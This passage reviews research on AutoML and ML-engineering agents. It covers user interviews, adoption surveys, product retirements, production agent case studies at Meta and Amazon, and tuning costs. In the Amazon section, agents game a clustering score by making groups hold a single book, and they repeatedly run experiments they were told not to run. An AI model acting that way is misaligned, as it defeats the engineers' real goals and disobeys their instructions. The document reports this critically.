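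Xin and colleagues also conclude that AutoML empowers novices, but they classed only two of their interviewees as novices. The interviewees averaged ten years of programming and five of machine learning, and the two novices were classed that way because they had no formal training in the field. One was the chief technology officer of a machine-learning software company, with eight years of experience, who said that AutoML had slowed development. It had offered so many unfamiliar types of model that the officer kept stopping to investigate them. The other managed supply-chain programmes and had worked with machine learning for 18 months. This manager was enthusiastic because business units could now use it without "a massive engagement with multiple consultants in multiple different teams". Their evidence that beginners benefit is therefore one beginner's account, supported by experienced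 people who had watched colleagues take up the tools.

### How much automation people want

Crisan and Fiore-Gartland interviewed 29 analysts and managers, of whom eight were using AutoML, ten were experimenting with it, and eleven knew about it but had no plans to use it. They describe three uses. Data scientists hand routine modelling to AutoML to free their time. People at all levels build quick prototypes, often to show a client what might be possible before anybody spends money on it. Some organisations want staff without training to build their own models.

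How much automation people wanted depended on their expertise. According to Crisan and Fiore-Gartland, specialists are happy with full automation for routine jobs and prototypes but want to steer the tool in other work. Business analysts want it to do the modelling for them and guide them through the rest. The evidence about business analysts is mostly second-hand, however, because only one of the 29 participants came close to being an untrained user. Crisan and Fiore-Gartland, who worked for the visualisation company Tableau, say that other studies need to test their scheme.

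Many of the specialists distrusted novices more than they distrusted the software. One manager wanted to restrict AutoML to data scientists and compared careless use of it to giving a child a loaded gun. An analyst thought a "knowledge gap" was widening because people could now build models without learning how they work. A telecommunications manager disagreed, saying that analysts could make small predictions themselves. "You can either do good or you can do nothing," the manager said, because staff with doctorates would do it better but never had the time.

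These views conflict less than they seem to, because they rest on different assumptions about who, if anyone, would otherwise have built the model. An analyst's model is probably worse than a specialist's, but a rough model may well be better than none, provided someone notices when it is wrong. The interviews can't show whether the more common alternative is a specialist's model or no model at all. The specialists were describing other people's mistakes, and they had some interest in keeping the work to themselves.

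### Limits, workarounds and giving up

For *AutoML in The Wild* (2023), Sun, Song and colleagues interviewed 19 users between May and July 2022. Their main problems were that they couldn't adapt the tools to their field, couldn't see how the tools reached a result, and worried about uploading private data. Most had found workarounds. Some removed names and addresses from their data before uploading it, and others ran the software on their own machines. A health charity in Kenya needed to handle Swahili without translating it first, so it was building its own platform, which would also save it a lot of money.

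Some workarounds were weaker than they looked. An engineer in finance checked a new credit-scoring model against the company's old one and suspected a fault if their scores differed much. This would catch a badly broken model, but it would also count against a model whose scores differed because they were better.

Workarounds also take skill. Sun and colleagues found that experienced users modified or replaced the tools, while people with less expertise mostly relied on the features they were given. One researcher with little coding experience used a speech service that kept hearing "7 to 9" as "729". She couldn't change the software, so she asked the people in her study to say "7 to 9 AM" instead. A limitation that costs an engineer an afternoon could end a beginner's project. (Her service was closer to a ready-made speech recogniser than to a search for a model, which shows how loosely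 people use the word "AutoML".)

Interviewees can also be wrong about the products. One engineer said that his company had built its own platform because platforms from firms like Google and Amazon did not support tabular data. But *Assessing the Use of AutoML for Data-Driven Software Engineering* lists both companies' tools as supporting it, and Xin and colleagues had described tabular data as the main focus of most tools a year before the engineer's interview. His statement is still good evidence of why the company built its own platform.

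Six of the 16 AutoML users Xin and colleagues studied had gone back to building models by hand for critical projects, where they had to explain every choice. A data scientist in healthcare had a model that the tool reported as 94% accurate, but it was much less accurate when the team ran it themselves. The team spent hours trying to understand the model's structure and eventually abandoned AutoML.

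In Sun and colleagues' interviews, the decision to use AutoML often depended on how serious a mistake would be. The Kenyan charity was satisfied with about 80% accuracy for its chatbot, while others ruled out AutoML for reading medical scans. Some of them doubted its accuracy, and others objected that nobody could hold it accountable for an error. Better search methods would address the doubts about accuracy, but not the question of who is responsible for errors.

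Companies have changed their products since these interviews, but some of the complaints still apply. Narayanan (2025), in *Designing for Ethical AI*, tested eight tools on hiring data while acting as a business user without technical training. Few warned about bias against particular groups, and most gave the user little control over it.

### Why experts still tune by hand

Some specialists avoid automated tuning even though they could easily learn to use it. To find out why, Hasebrook, Morsbach and colleagues interviewed 20 practitioners, most of them academics, and then ran an online survey for *Practitioner Motives to Select Hyperparameter Optimization Methods* (2022). Of the 71 people who answered the survey's main questions, 31 finished it. More respondents had used manual tuning than any other method, followed by Bayesian optimisation, grid search and random search. But the question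 was which methods they had ever used, and most named at least three, so the result doesn't show that practitioners do most of their tuning by hand.

The interviews revealed six goals people have when they tune. The table shows the share of survey respondents who had pursued each goal and whether that goal is a reason to keep tuning by hand.

| Goal | Share | A reason against automation? |
|---|---|---|
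| Improve the model's performance | over 97% | No |
| Reduce the computing needed | 77% | Mostly a gap in the tools |
| Reduce the practitioner's effort | 76% | A gap in the tools |
| Understand the model better | 69% | Partly |
| Satisfy requirements | 63% | Only where nobody can turn them into a score |
| Meet the expectations of an audience | 58% | No, a matter of custom |

On performance, respondents saw little difference between the methods, so it gives them no reason to prefer manual tuning.

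Interviewees who knew their model well believed they could find good settings in fewer trials than a search would need, so they tuned by hand when each trial took a lot of compute. Hasebrook and colleagues know of no firm evidence that people can beat the best search methods at this, and respondents who had tuned by hand to save compute mostly felt they had failed. Those who had used Bayesian optimisation were more satisfied. Interviewees also complained, fairly, that the software did not use what they already knew, such as how two settings affect each other. Researchers have developed versions of Bayesian optimisation that accept such knowledge, so tools can fix this.

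Users complained about the effort of installing the tools and connecting them to their existing systems. They had to wrap their models in extra code and write scripts to run the search on shared machines. Some would not set up a new tool however good its results were. One said that a dashboard for starting and coordinating runs mattered most, and that he would refuse even a "mega highly optimized" search tool without one. Respondents did not find that manual tuning saved them effort either, and thought grid search and random search saved the most.

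The best reason to tune by hand is to understand the model. An interviewee would guess what a setting does, change it and see at once whether the guess was right. Someone who is given only the best settings doesn't learn this way, which may help explain why AutoDS users were less confident in their models than people who wrote their own code. People who understand a model also have a better chance of repairing it. But respondents considered Bayesian optimisation suitable for learning about a model too, and software can report how much each setting affected the score. A practitioner could run the search and then study its record, though that takes more discipline than learning along the way.

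One interviewee preferred manual tuning because the model's output had to change smoothly, a requirement that was hard to express as a number. Many other requirements, such as a limit on memory or response time, are easy to measure, and tools can search for settings that satisfy them.

The last goal is mostly about academic habits. Two researchers chose grid search, which is also automated, because their readers knew it and they didn't want to spend part of a paper explaining Bayesian optimisation. Another researcher thought Bayesian optimisation was more suitable but tuned by hand because the research community valued manual tuning.

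Hasebrook and colleagues also list 14 circumstances that affect the choice:

- Three concern the practitioner's knowledge: understanding of the search method, understanding of the model, and past experience.
- Four are social: the audience's acceptance of advanced methods, the literature, the opinions of colleagues, and competition for shared computers. One scientist tuned by hand to avoid arguments over computing time.
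- Seven are technical: the available compute, the cost of each trial, the size of the search space, whether trials can run side by side, whether the user can trace what the search did, whether the software is already installed, and how easy it is to use.

Ease of use and the size of the search space had the most influence, and social circumstances had the least. Most of the technical items describe scarce computers or unfinished software, and neither is a reason to prefer human judgement. Understanding the model is a better argument for it, because it can help a person choose a better next trial than the software would. The co-authors include Frank Hutter and other developers of search methods, who might be expected to blame how the tools are presented rather than the methods. The data support that view on most points, but less so on understanding, which 69% of respondents had sought.

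### How many teams have adopted the tools

Interviews can show why people follow a practice, but not how common it is. *AutoML Adoption in ML Software* (van der Blom, Serban and colleagues, 2021) draws on two surveys of teams that build software with machine learning. In the larger survey, with 307 valid answers, 31% of respondents said their team had not adopted automated model selection and tuning at all, 35% said it had done so partially, 26% mostly and 8% completely. In the later survey, with 67 answers, about 20% said their team had not adopted it at all.

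Even these figures are uncertain. The larger survey asked whether a team "can" select and tune models automatically, so some people may have answered yes even though they rarely do it. The later survey asked whether the team does so, which should have lowered the figure. Reported adoption was higher instead, so the two surveys probably reached different kinds of team.

Teams with more than two years of machine learning experience used automated tuning more than newer teams did, and research laboratories and technology companies used it more than governments and other businesses. Van der Blom and colleagues consider this somewhat at odds with the idea that AutoML opens the field to people with less expertise. An academic they interviewed suggested that experience matters because it is hard to judge how long to let a tool run before it starts to overfit, and people learn this only with practice.

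The survey is a weak test of access because it covered people who already worked in machine-learning teams. It would probably have missed a physician or shop owner who built one model with a web service. It does show that, within such teams, the tools' most regular users were not the people who lacked experience.

*Assessing the Use of AutoML for Data-Driven Software Engineering* reports a survey of 45 AutoML users, mostly machine-learning engineers. A third used it regularly and half on selected projects. These shares don't show how common AutoML is among engineers, because the researchers left out six people who had never used it. All 45 used it to train models, 73% to evaluate them and 44% to build features. Nobody ran it without a person involved. About half chose the methods and settings themselves before the tool started, and 27% approved its suggestions before it carried them out.

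Only five respondents used AutoML to prepare data, but few prepared data at all. Six cleaned it, seven labelled it and eight collected it. The low number using AutoML is therefore weak evidence that automation stops at modelling. One respondent called the tools' support for data preparation "garbage", but was repeating what colleagues had said.

The paper cites supporting evidence from an analysis of about 22,000 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, which found that developers mostly used AutoML for training and evaluation. The analysis relies on records of what developers did rather than on their memories or opinions, but it leaves out work that companies keep private.

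### Where the working time goes

Users in Xin and colleagues' study estimated that they spent about half their time preparing data and did roughly 80% of the preparation tasks by hand. One of Crisan and Fiore-Gartland's interviewees said the team spent 40–50% of its time combining data from different sources. Another described writing a lot of code to prepare the data and very little for the model, and said the remaining effort went into delivery to the customer. These are rough estimates from memory. The time shares are lower than the 60–80% that Zöller and Huber cited for cleaning data and building features, but the studies divide the work differently.

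Such shares limit how much time automation can save. If modelling takes a fraction m of a project and a tool makes it k times as fast, the project takes

1 − m + m/k

of its former time. Suppose that preparation takes 50% of a project, modelling 30%, and reporting and deployment 20%. A tool that makes modelling ten times as fast brings the total down to 0.7 + 0.03 = 73%. If the tool sped up only the tuning, and tuning took 4% of the time, as in Zöller and Huber's figure, the saving would be less than 4%. Some of Xin and colleagues' users reported that development had become about ten times as fast. With preparation at half the total, that can't be true of a whole project, so they were probably thinking of the modelling alone.

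The figures fit the claim that AutoML leaves people with most of the work, but they don't show that expertise has moved. Data preparation already took up much of data scientists' time before these tools existed, and none of the studies measured the same team before and after it adopted AutoML. The tools seem largely to have taken over one step and left the others unchanged.

The tools also create some new work. A data scientist at an educational software company had to restructure the data for every project so that a cloud tool would accept it, which was "not something that we would have done" without the tool. Some users in Sun and colleagues' study redrew the tools' charts by hand because clients couldn't follow them. Skill in modelling also remained useful. Five users in Xin and colleagues' study relied on it when they built models by hand to check the automated ones.

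Quaranta, Azevedo and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *A Multivocal Literature Review on the Benefits and Limitations of Industry-Leading AutoML*, which covers 162 academic and industry sources published between 2017 and 2022. They find that organisations use AutoML to add to human expertise rather than replace it, and that the tools still require skilled users. Two-thirds of the sources were blogs and other material that was not peer reviewed, so the review is better at collecting reported experiences than at checking their accuracy.

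All of this research depends on what users notice. If the clinic had trained its model on the missed-appointment fee and nobody had realised, its staff would tell an interviewer that the tool worked well. In the survey of 45 engineers, 73% had high or very high confidence in their AutoML results, while 51% rated the transparency of the process as low or very low. Many of them must have trusted results they could not fully inspect. Their confidence may be justified, but confirming that would require checking the models.

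The samples also leave out many people who couldn't get the tools to work for them. Researchers recruited current or past users, often through personal contacts, so a beginner who gave up on a product after an evening had little chance of taking part. Someone who used AutoML inside a spreadsheet or database and never learned the name would also have been hard to find. The interviews can establish that a problem or workaround exists, but not how often it occurs or whether beginners succeed more often than they fail.

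### Surveys since the arrival of coding agents

Coding agents now do some of the work those users did by hand, although *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (2025), a review of research systems, notes that they work only on fixed datasets, while a company's data keep changing. But an engineer who found in 2022 that a tool could not be adapted might now ask an agent to write the missing part. The older complaints about customisation are therefore a poor guide to current tools, but the question of who is responsible for a mistake has not changed.

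The recent surveys cover wider groups than AutoML users. In May 2026 the programmers' website Stack Overflow asked its users about agents at work. *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 47% strongly agreed that accuracy was a concern, down from 57% a year earlier. For security the share fell from 56% to 44%, and the share who saw cost as a barrier fell from 53% to 38%. People still monitored most of the agents they used, much as the AutoML engineers had kept a person involved.

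Some of the fall may come from a change in who answered. Our World in Data warns that Stack Overflow's annual survey is not a random sample, because people choose to take part and frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see it. The question about using AI tools also changed in 2026, so adoption is harder to compare across years.

Fewer figures cover data scientists in particular. Food Logistics' *No-Code, Low-Code Adoption on the Rise* reports a survey in which 18% of respondents used no-code analytics platforms, more than double the share a year earlier. The survey came from Gurobi, which sells optimisation software, and no-code analytics is a broader category than AutoML. Even so, the figure suggests that such platforms were spreading from a low base.

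Download counts don't rely on self-report, but they are hard to interpret. Probabl's *Which AI agents are data scientists* reports that scikit-learn, the free library on which auto-sklearn was built, was downloaded 2 billion times in a year, up 93%. Probabl suspects that coding agents caused much of the increase, because downloads of the library and of the agents' software rose together, but says it can't prove this. An agent may reinstall the library each time it starts a job, so downloads could double without any more people building models.

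Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), the survey most relevant to access, covers people who analyse data but are not machine-learning engineers. It surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March. About 81% had tried chatbots for research, but only 20% had adopted coding agents. Researchers with typically male names were twice as likely to use agents as those with typically female names, and researchers at top universities were 40% more likely to use them than those elsewhere. Anthropic sells one of the leading agents, but these gaps do not make its product look better. In their first years of use, they had spread fastest among researchers at universities that could already afford the most help, even though agents take instructions in ordinary English and so should require less programming skill than older tools.

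## Products and production systems: how far the tools have spread

Retirement notices, release notes and engineering papers record what a company sells, what it has stopped selling and what its own engineers run. Unlike survey results, they don't depend on who responds. But they rarely include customer numbers, and companies write them about themselves, so a notice that a product has closed is more reliable than a description of what its successor can do.

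### Libraries, cloud services and download counts

Some large technology companies built tuning services for their own engineers. Google built one called Vizier and rents a version of it to its cloud customers. Programmers elsewhere can install free libraries such as Optuna, which offers TPE and other search methods, or Amazon's AutoGluon. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also sell cloud services that need little or no code.

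Downloads are a common but unreliable measure of how far a free library has spread. For a library such as scikit-learn, they can rise without any more people building models. They can also undercount users, since a company may download one copy and share it with hundreds of staff.

Download counts can change just because a tool is packaged differently. Databricks, which sells a platform for storing and analysing data, used to install its AutoML library on customers' machines automatically. Customers with the newest version of its machine-learning software have to install the library themselves, so its downloads could rise even if fewer people use it.

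### What Google and Databricks withdrew

In the summer of 2024, Google Cloud closed its original AutoML services for images, tables, text and video, and moved customers to equivalents on its newer platform, Vertex AI. Customers could still build much the same things after that move, but later closures ended two of the products altogether.

| Product | Status | Where the company sends users |
|---|---|---|
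| Google AutoML for text | Training ended in September 2024, existing models in June 2025 | Prompts and tuning for Gemini |
| Google AutoML for video | Ended in July 2025 | Tuning for Gemini |
| Google AutoML for images and tables, current versions | Not on the retirement list in July 2026 | |
| Databricks AutoML library | No longer built in from version 18.0 of the machine-learning runtime | The same library, which users install themselves |
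| Databricks automated forecasting | Maintained, as a public preview | |

Gemini is Google's general-purpose language model, which also accepts images and video. Google's list includes every older AutoML product it closed. The current image and tabular tools are not on the list, which is good evidence that they still run.

The information about Databricks comes from a thread on the company's support forum, *AutoML on Azure Databricks as of June 2026*, in which nepiskopos (2026) asked why a team's automated forecasting had suddenly stopped working. A Databricks employee replied that AutoML was "still around and actively used" and explained the change in version 18.0.

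The problem is an example of the expertise that AutoML leaves to its users. The team had moved its systems behind a private network. Two types of forecasting model then failed during tuning, and a third trained properly but would not deploy. Another forum member worked out that the tuning step was probably failing because it downloads software from the internet, which the new network blocked. The employee agreed, and added that the third type might be failing because two numerical libraries had incompatible versions. The search apparently worked properly, so an expert in tuning might not have helped much. To get a forecast, the team needed someone who understood network permissions and software dependencies.

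### Two explanations for the retirements

One explanation is that the products failed. Companies seldom close services that sell well, and a library that most customers relied on would probably have stayed in the default installation. The interviews with practitioners give this some support, since several users had abandoned AutoML for important projects because they couldn't see inside the models or adapt them.

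The other explanation is that general models can now do the same job. In 2018, a firm that wanted to sort customer emails into complaints and orders had to collect labelled examples and train a classifier. Now it can describe the two categories to Gemini in a sentence, and tune Gemini on its own examples if the description isn't enough. A service that trains a separate small model for each customer has much less to offer such a firm.

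The second explanation fits the pattern of Google's closures better. If customers had rejected automated model-building in general, Google would have had little reason to keep the tabular tool. Google closed the text service, which did the kind of work language models handle best. It kept the service that predicts a number from a company's own spreadsheet, a task that suits language models less well. Google also kept the image tool, which fits this explanation less neatly because Gemini accepts images too. Customers may still want small, cheap image classifiers for a single task, but the retirement list gives no reasons.

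The Databricks change is harder to interpret because the company sells a coding agent that does much of what its AutoML library did, which gives it a commercial reason to move customers to the agent whether or not they were satisfied with the library. Usage figures from before and after each closure would help to distinguish between the explanations, as would knowing whether Google's former text customers tuned Gemini, wrote prompts or gave up.

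If their work did move to general models, they now have a different kind of access. Seger and colleagues distinguish letting more people use AI from letting more people develop it. A charity that trained its own text classifier with AutoML was developing a model, in a modest way. If it now sends each text to Gemini with an instruction, it is using someone else's model. It may well get better results for less effort, and it needs labelled examples only to check the answers. But the number of organisations that build models would fall, even though more organisations could classify text.

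### Agents as products

The companies that sold AutoML now sell agents. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, added one to its notebooks in November 2025. According to AWS's *Introducing Amazon SageMaker Data Agent for analytics and AI/ML development* (2025), a customer describes an objective in plain language, and the agent writes a plan and the code to carry it out. A month later, AWS previewed an agent that helps developers adapt existing language models to their own data. According to *New serverless model customization capability in Amazon SageMaker AI* (2025), it can generate artificial training examples, check data quality, and handle training and evaluation.

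By May 2026, AWS was promising an agent that would turn a "months-long process into a workflow completed in days or hours" (*Amazon SageMaker AI launches AI agent experience for model customization*, 2026). The announcement lists the steps in that process: defining the goal and success criteria, preparing data, choosing models, running experiments, and finding the cheapest way to deploy the result. The older tools covered two or three of these steps.

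Databricks has a similar product, Genie Code. In *What's New in the AI Platform*, Sundaresan and Del Balso (2026) present it as a coding agent for the whole life of a model, including feature engineering, deployment and monitoring. A principal engineer at the manufacturer Danfoss reports going from raw data to a production-ready workflow in 90 minutes.

Sundaresan and Del Balso list questions that they think a generic coding agent can't answer, including "Will this feature leak future information into the model?" They say Genie Code can do better because it can check the company's own records of where each column comes from and how data moves through its systems. In the clinic's case, such records might show that the fee column stays empty until after the appointment, so an agent that checked them could reject the column. This depends on someone having kept the records, and Sundaresan and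 Del Balso support their claim with customers' testimonials rather than a test in which the agent had to find planted leaks.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models and datasets, has released a free agent called ml-intern that also does this work. Roucher, one of its builders, says in the launch post *ml-intern* that it automates post-training, the further training that makes a general language model better at particular tasks. The agent reads research papers, repairs or creates datasets, runs training jobs and investigates failures. Roucher reports a gain of 22 percentage points in ten hours on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The significance of that gain depends on the starting model, since a weak model has far more room to improve than a strong one.

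Traditional tuning continues inside these products. In *stratum*, Phani, Strauss and Schelter (2026) report that large enterprises are increasingly adopting such agents. They describe how the agents inspect the data, write several complete modelling programs, then refine the preparation steps and hyperparameters of the best ones according to their scores on held-out data. The search has the same structure as Auto-WEKA's, with a language model proposing the candidates.

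### A search bar at Meta

Meta engineers Li, Liang and Raj (2026) give a fuller account of agents in a working product. Their paper, *MLE Agents*, describes agents that improved the model behind a search bar. When a user taps the bar, before typing anything, the model ranks a list of suggested searches. The model is part of a system that handles more than a billion requests a day. An engineer working on it would normally think of a change, write the code, train the model, check its scores, and then test it on real users.

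The agents took over the middle of this cycle. In each round, Claude Opus 4.8 looked through Meta's code and published research for ideas, chose about seven changes and wrote the code. Each changed model then trained on 64 graphics processors. The team ran a "variance probe" alongside them to measure how much scores moved by chance. The system kept a change if it beat the probe by a set margin and otherwise recorded it as a failure.

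An earlier version of the system had run into three obstacles, the first of which was slow feedback. Karpathy's agent got a result every five minutes, but each of Meta's trials took between six and ten hours, and the earlier version ran them one at a time. The team then ran each round's candidates in parallel. Trials also became faster, averaging about four hours. The later version completed 1,097 experiments in 31 days. Even at the faster speed, running them one at a time would have taken about six months.

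The second obstacle was that better scores in development didn't reliably lead to better results with users. The earlier version tried to improve a measure of how well the model predicted clicks. Much of that score came from cases where it was obvious what the user wanted, so a model could improve it without making the suggestions more useful. The engineers went back over past experiments and found that predicting what people did after the click was a better guide to success with real users. They gave the agents a new objective to minimise:

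L = 0.3 × NE(click) + 0.7 × NE(later actions).

Normalised entropy (NE) is a model's log loss divided by the log loss of a model that always predicts the average rate. Lower is better, and 1 means that the model has learned nothing useful. The agents reduced the existing model's L from 0.661 to 0.639.

The third obstacle was that improvements stopped after the early successes. The earlier version once made eight changes in a row to the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, and all eight failed before an engineer redirected it. It also received its entire history as one long text, and 33.8% of the code it produced was unusable. The team replaced the history with a short summary, a list of ideas that had already failed, and strict rules for the format of the answer. They also limited the past successes it saw to recent ones not yet built into the model. Unusable output fell to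 0.8%. Even after these changes, the agents found their best model well before the end of the campaign, and the later experiments added nothing.

### What the 325 accepted changes amount to

The system accepted 325 of the 1,097 changes, or 29.6%. The earlier version had accepted 10 of 64, or 15.6%. But it had a different objective and ran under different conditions, so Li and colleagues say the comparison is not controlled.

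Many of the 325 may have passed by luck. The team set the margin for acceptance at 0.0005, the average difference it had seen in past variance probes. If chance differences between identical runs follow a normal curve, their average size is about 0.8 standard deviations. A change with no effect at all would then beat the probe by more than the margin with probability

P(Z > 0.8) ≈ 0.21,

or about once in five tries. All the candidates in a round also faced the same probe, so one unlucky probe could let several useless changes through. Li and colleagues treat the acceptances as steps in a search rather than as proven improvements, and they note that some of the accepted changes made the objective worse.

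The live test is much better evidence, because it used new data and real users' behaviour. For more than a week, some users got suggestions from the old model and others from the agents' final model. Search volume was 0.23% higher with the new model, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.08% to 0.38%. The gain is small but probably real, and on a service of this size it affects many searches. The new model also made the search page slower to appear. The objective did not include speed, so the agents were not optimising for it, and people had to decide whether the gain was worth the delay.

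The test compared a new model with an old one, so it does not show how the agents compare with engineers. A team of engineers given the same month and 360,000 GPU-hours might have done as well or better.

Li and colleagues emphasise that several changes were designs the team had never tried. The agents did add new components, such as a learned gate that controls how much of the attention mechanism's output passes on, but ordinary tuning contributed at least as much. Four of the ten largest contributions listed in the paper, including the top two, adjusted the weights of different prediction errors, the amount of smoothing applied to the labels, or a standard setting that limits overfitting. These four make up about half of the listed improvement. As with Karpathy's code, a conventional search could have made these adjustments but not added the gate.

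The engineers stayed involved throughout, setting the objective, suggesting directions when progress stalled, and ruling out ideas that kept failing. They also shortened one phase of training so that the results would be fit to deploy, then reviewed the final model and ran the live test. Li and colleagues conclude that the engineer becomes a "research director", a job that takes more knowledge of the field than carrying out experiments does. Their account partly supports this, since correcting the objective took an understanding of how people use the search bar. They didn't measure how many engineers the work needed before and after.

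### Other agents in production

Amazon's experience with book recommendations was similar. Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, ran a version of Karpathy's loop on two systems for twelve weeks, completing more than 220 experiments. The first system places books bought by the same people close together. After four engineer-weeks of manual work, a customer's next purchase was among the six closest books 3.79% of the time. The agents raised this 1.82-fold, to about 6.9%. Without being asked, they also designed a text-only fallback that let the system cover 5.8 times as many books.

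These are large gains, but the agents worked longer than the engineers had, and the score is based on past purchases rather than a live test. Meta's first attempt shows how misleading such a score can be.

Agents on both Amazon systems repeated mistakes they had already recorded, even though the systems were very different. An experiment on the first took 9 to 19 hours and cost about 760 times as much as one on the second. The agent on the second system had instructions not to test training for 100 epochs again because it caused overfitting, but it did so at least six times. The agents also kept making tiny adjustments after a line of work was exhausted, and ignored the cost of experiments.

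How much checking was worthwhile depended on that cost. For the expensive system, the team added a second agent that repaired code before each run and a third that proposed a new direction when progress stalled. For the cheap one, letting bad experiments fail and then undoing them was enough, while a person changed direction between runs.

The second system sorts books into groups and smaller subgroups, and its score measures how similar the books in each group are. The agent raised the score by making the groups smaller, until many of the deepest ones held a single book, which is useless for someone browsing. The engineers limited the number of levels and added a measure of usability, but in 15 runs the agent never met all three of their targets at once. Chandran and colleagues conclude that the targets conflicted. An agent can't report a problem with its score if it treats the score as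 fixed.

Counts of successful experiments can also mislead. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) describes agents that ran 636 experiments on commercial recommendation models in about 25 days. Of these, 560 (88%) beat the model the business was using. But once a search has found a better model, every later experiment can beat the business's model without making further progress. In the longest-running part of the project, only 12 (about 6%) of the 197 experiments that built on earlier ones outperformed all their comparable predecessors.

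Results from live tests are harder to inflate. *PEAR* (2026) reports that agents working on a commercial search engine raised orders per daily user by 2.7% and 3.3% in two live tests. Unlike a fixed dataset, live traffic changes from week to week, so the best score so far may only reflect a good week. To address this, the system explores widely with tests that need few resources and runs live tests only on the most promising candidates.

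Insiders wrote the detailed accounts from Meta and Amazon, and companies have little reason to publish failed agent projects. The accounts show that agents can improve mature commercial models, but not how often they do.

### Specialists and novices

Specialists run the agents in all these production systems. At Meta and Amazon, the users are the teams that built the models. *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (2026), which describes a system for choosing advertisements, calls its agents a "force multiplier for ML engineers". People check the agents' work at the end of each stage. The agents are most useful for the many smaller models that experts rarely have time to improve. The telecommunications manager made a similar case for letting analysts build models, but here the extra help goes to the experts.

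Commercial products have also shifted toward technical users. Google launched Cloud AutoML for firms without specialists, and two of the services it grew into have closed. Sundaresan and Del Balso name data scientists and machine-learning engineers as Genie Code's users, and AWS addressed its December announcement to AI developers. Users who can't read the code that the new agents produce have to trust that it is right.

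Search and advertising also suit agents unusually well. These businesses record an outcome for every suggestion they show, and they can try a new model on a fraction of their users within days. The clinic can't test a model that quickly. Suppose it has 200 appointments a week and a better model would cut missed appointments from 10% to 9%. A live test with the usual statistical standards would need about 13,500 appointments in each of two groups, which is more than two and a half years of bookings. Meta's engineers discovered that their first objective was wrong by comparing it with live results, but the clinic would have to work out the right objective without that check.

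Some beginners have probably skipped these products. Someone with a spreadsheet can ask a general coding agent to build a model, and the agent will install a free library and run the search. The agent's provider would record this as ordinary use, and the library's maintainers would see one more download.

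## Cost and ownership: who can afford the search

Even when tuning software is free, somebody has to pay for the computing time each trial takes. An expert who knows a type of model might find good settings in five trials, while software without that knowledge might need 60. An organisation that replaces the expert with the software therefore spends less on skill and more on compute. If most organisations did this, compute rather than skill would limit who can build good models. The companies with the most computers would then have a lasting advantage, because people can learn skills from free courses but have to pay for compute.

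In March 2018, Jeff Dean, then head of AI at Google, suggested that a hundred times as much computing power might replace expertise in machine learning. Whether this would shut out smaller organisations depends on how much the computing costs, which varies enormously with the kind of model.

### What a search costs at 2026 prices

The basic formula is

cost = trials × cost per trial.

A trial on rented processors costs the hourly price multiplied by the number of processors and the hours they run. The H100, an Nvidia processor that many AI companies use, rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October, according to an index of actual transactions cited in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was $3.53. Massed Compute's price for the older A100 is $1.35 an hour in Mills's *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (2026), and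 the company's front page, *Rent NVIDIA Cloud GPUs On Demand*, lists processors from $0.43.

The table applies these prices to 60 trials, the number that gives random search a 95% chance of finding one of the best 5% of candidates.

| | Small table | Fine-tuned open model | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trial | 80 seconds on a $0.43 processor | 3 hours on one H100 | One full training run |
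| Cost per trial | 1 cent | $8.22 | $300 million |
| Cost of 60 trials | $0.57 | $493 | $18 billion |

The trial lengths in the first two columns are assumptions. Eighty seconds is generous for a table the size of the clinic's, even with eight-fold cross-validation. The clinic could run the whole search on an office computer. Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further on new data. A model that needs eight H100s instead of one would cost about $3,900 to tune this way, which many small firms could still afford.

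Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates that put the most expensive training run so far in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. At a round $300 million each, sixty such runs would cost $18 billion. That is more than a third of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to spending on compute this year, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). No laboratory could tune its largest model by training it sixty times, so they all need another method.

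Between these extremes, the value of an automated search depends on the size of the business. The agents that improved Meta's search bar raised search volume by 0.23%, using 360,000 GPU-hours that would cost almost $1 million at October's H100 price. A shop whose customers make 1,000 searches a day would gain about two a day from the same improvement and could never recover the cost. Large companies can afford more automated searching and also gain more from each small improvement.

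### How architecture search became cheap

Neural architecture search once seemed to show that only the rich could afford automation. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) trained one network to design others and rewarded it based on their validation accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the search found a network that performed better than most human-designed ones.

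The search ran on 800 GPUs. *Neural Architecture Search: Insights from 1000 Papers* (2023) reports that it took two weeks, while *Neural Architecture Search: A Survey* (2018) reports three to four. Four weeks would be 22,400 GPU-days. *NSGA-Net* (2018) lists 22,400 GPU-hours, which is probably a mistake, since 800 GPUs would complete that many in 28 hours. At 50 cents per GPU-hour, a typical cloud price in 2018, four weeks would have cost about $270,000, and two weeks half that.

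By 2018 a method called ENAS needed less than 16 hours on a single GPU, or about $8 at the same price. Zoph and Le had trained every candidate from scratch, but in ENAS the candidates are parts of one large network and share its weights, so most of the training happens only once. DARTS, published the same year, took about four GPU-days. It gives each design option an adjustable strength and trains these strengths much as it trains ordinary weights, which avoids testing whole designs one by one. In *Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours*, Dong and Yang (2019) combined this approach with sampling a single design at each step, and their network misclassified only 2.82% of the test images.

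This fall in cost, more than ten-thousandfold in about two years, came mostly from better methods that researchers devised and published. Cheaper processors had little to do with it. Skill replaced compute, which is the reverse of what the entrenchment argument predicts. The cheaper methods score candidates somewhat less accurately, because a candidate's score with shared weights only approximates what it would achieve if trained alone.

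### The emissions estimate and its correction

Automated search kept its reputation for waste after its costs fell, partly because Emma Strubell and colleagues estimated in 2019 that Google's search for the Evolved Transformer, a language-processing network, would have emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) put the actual figure at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower.

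Most of the gap arose because Strubell's team wrongly assumed that every trial was full-size, when Google's researchers had searched with a small proxy task and trained only the winning designs at full size. This made the estimate 18.7 times too high even for an average data centre. Google's more efficient processors and data centres account for the remaining factor of about 4.7.

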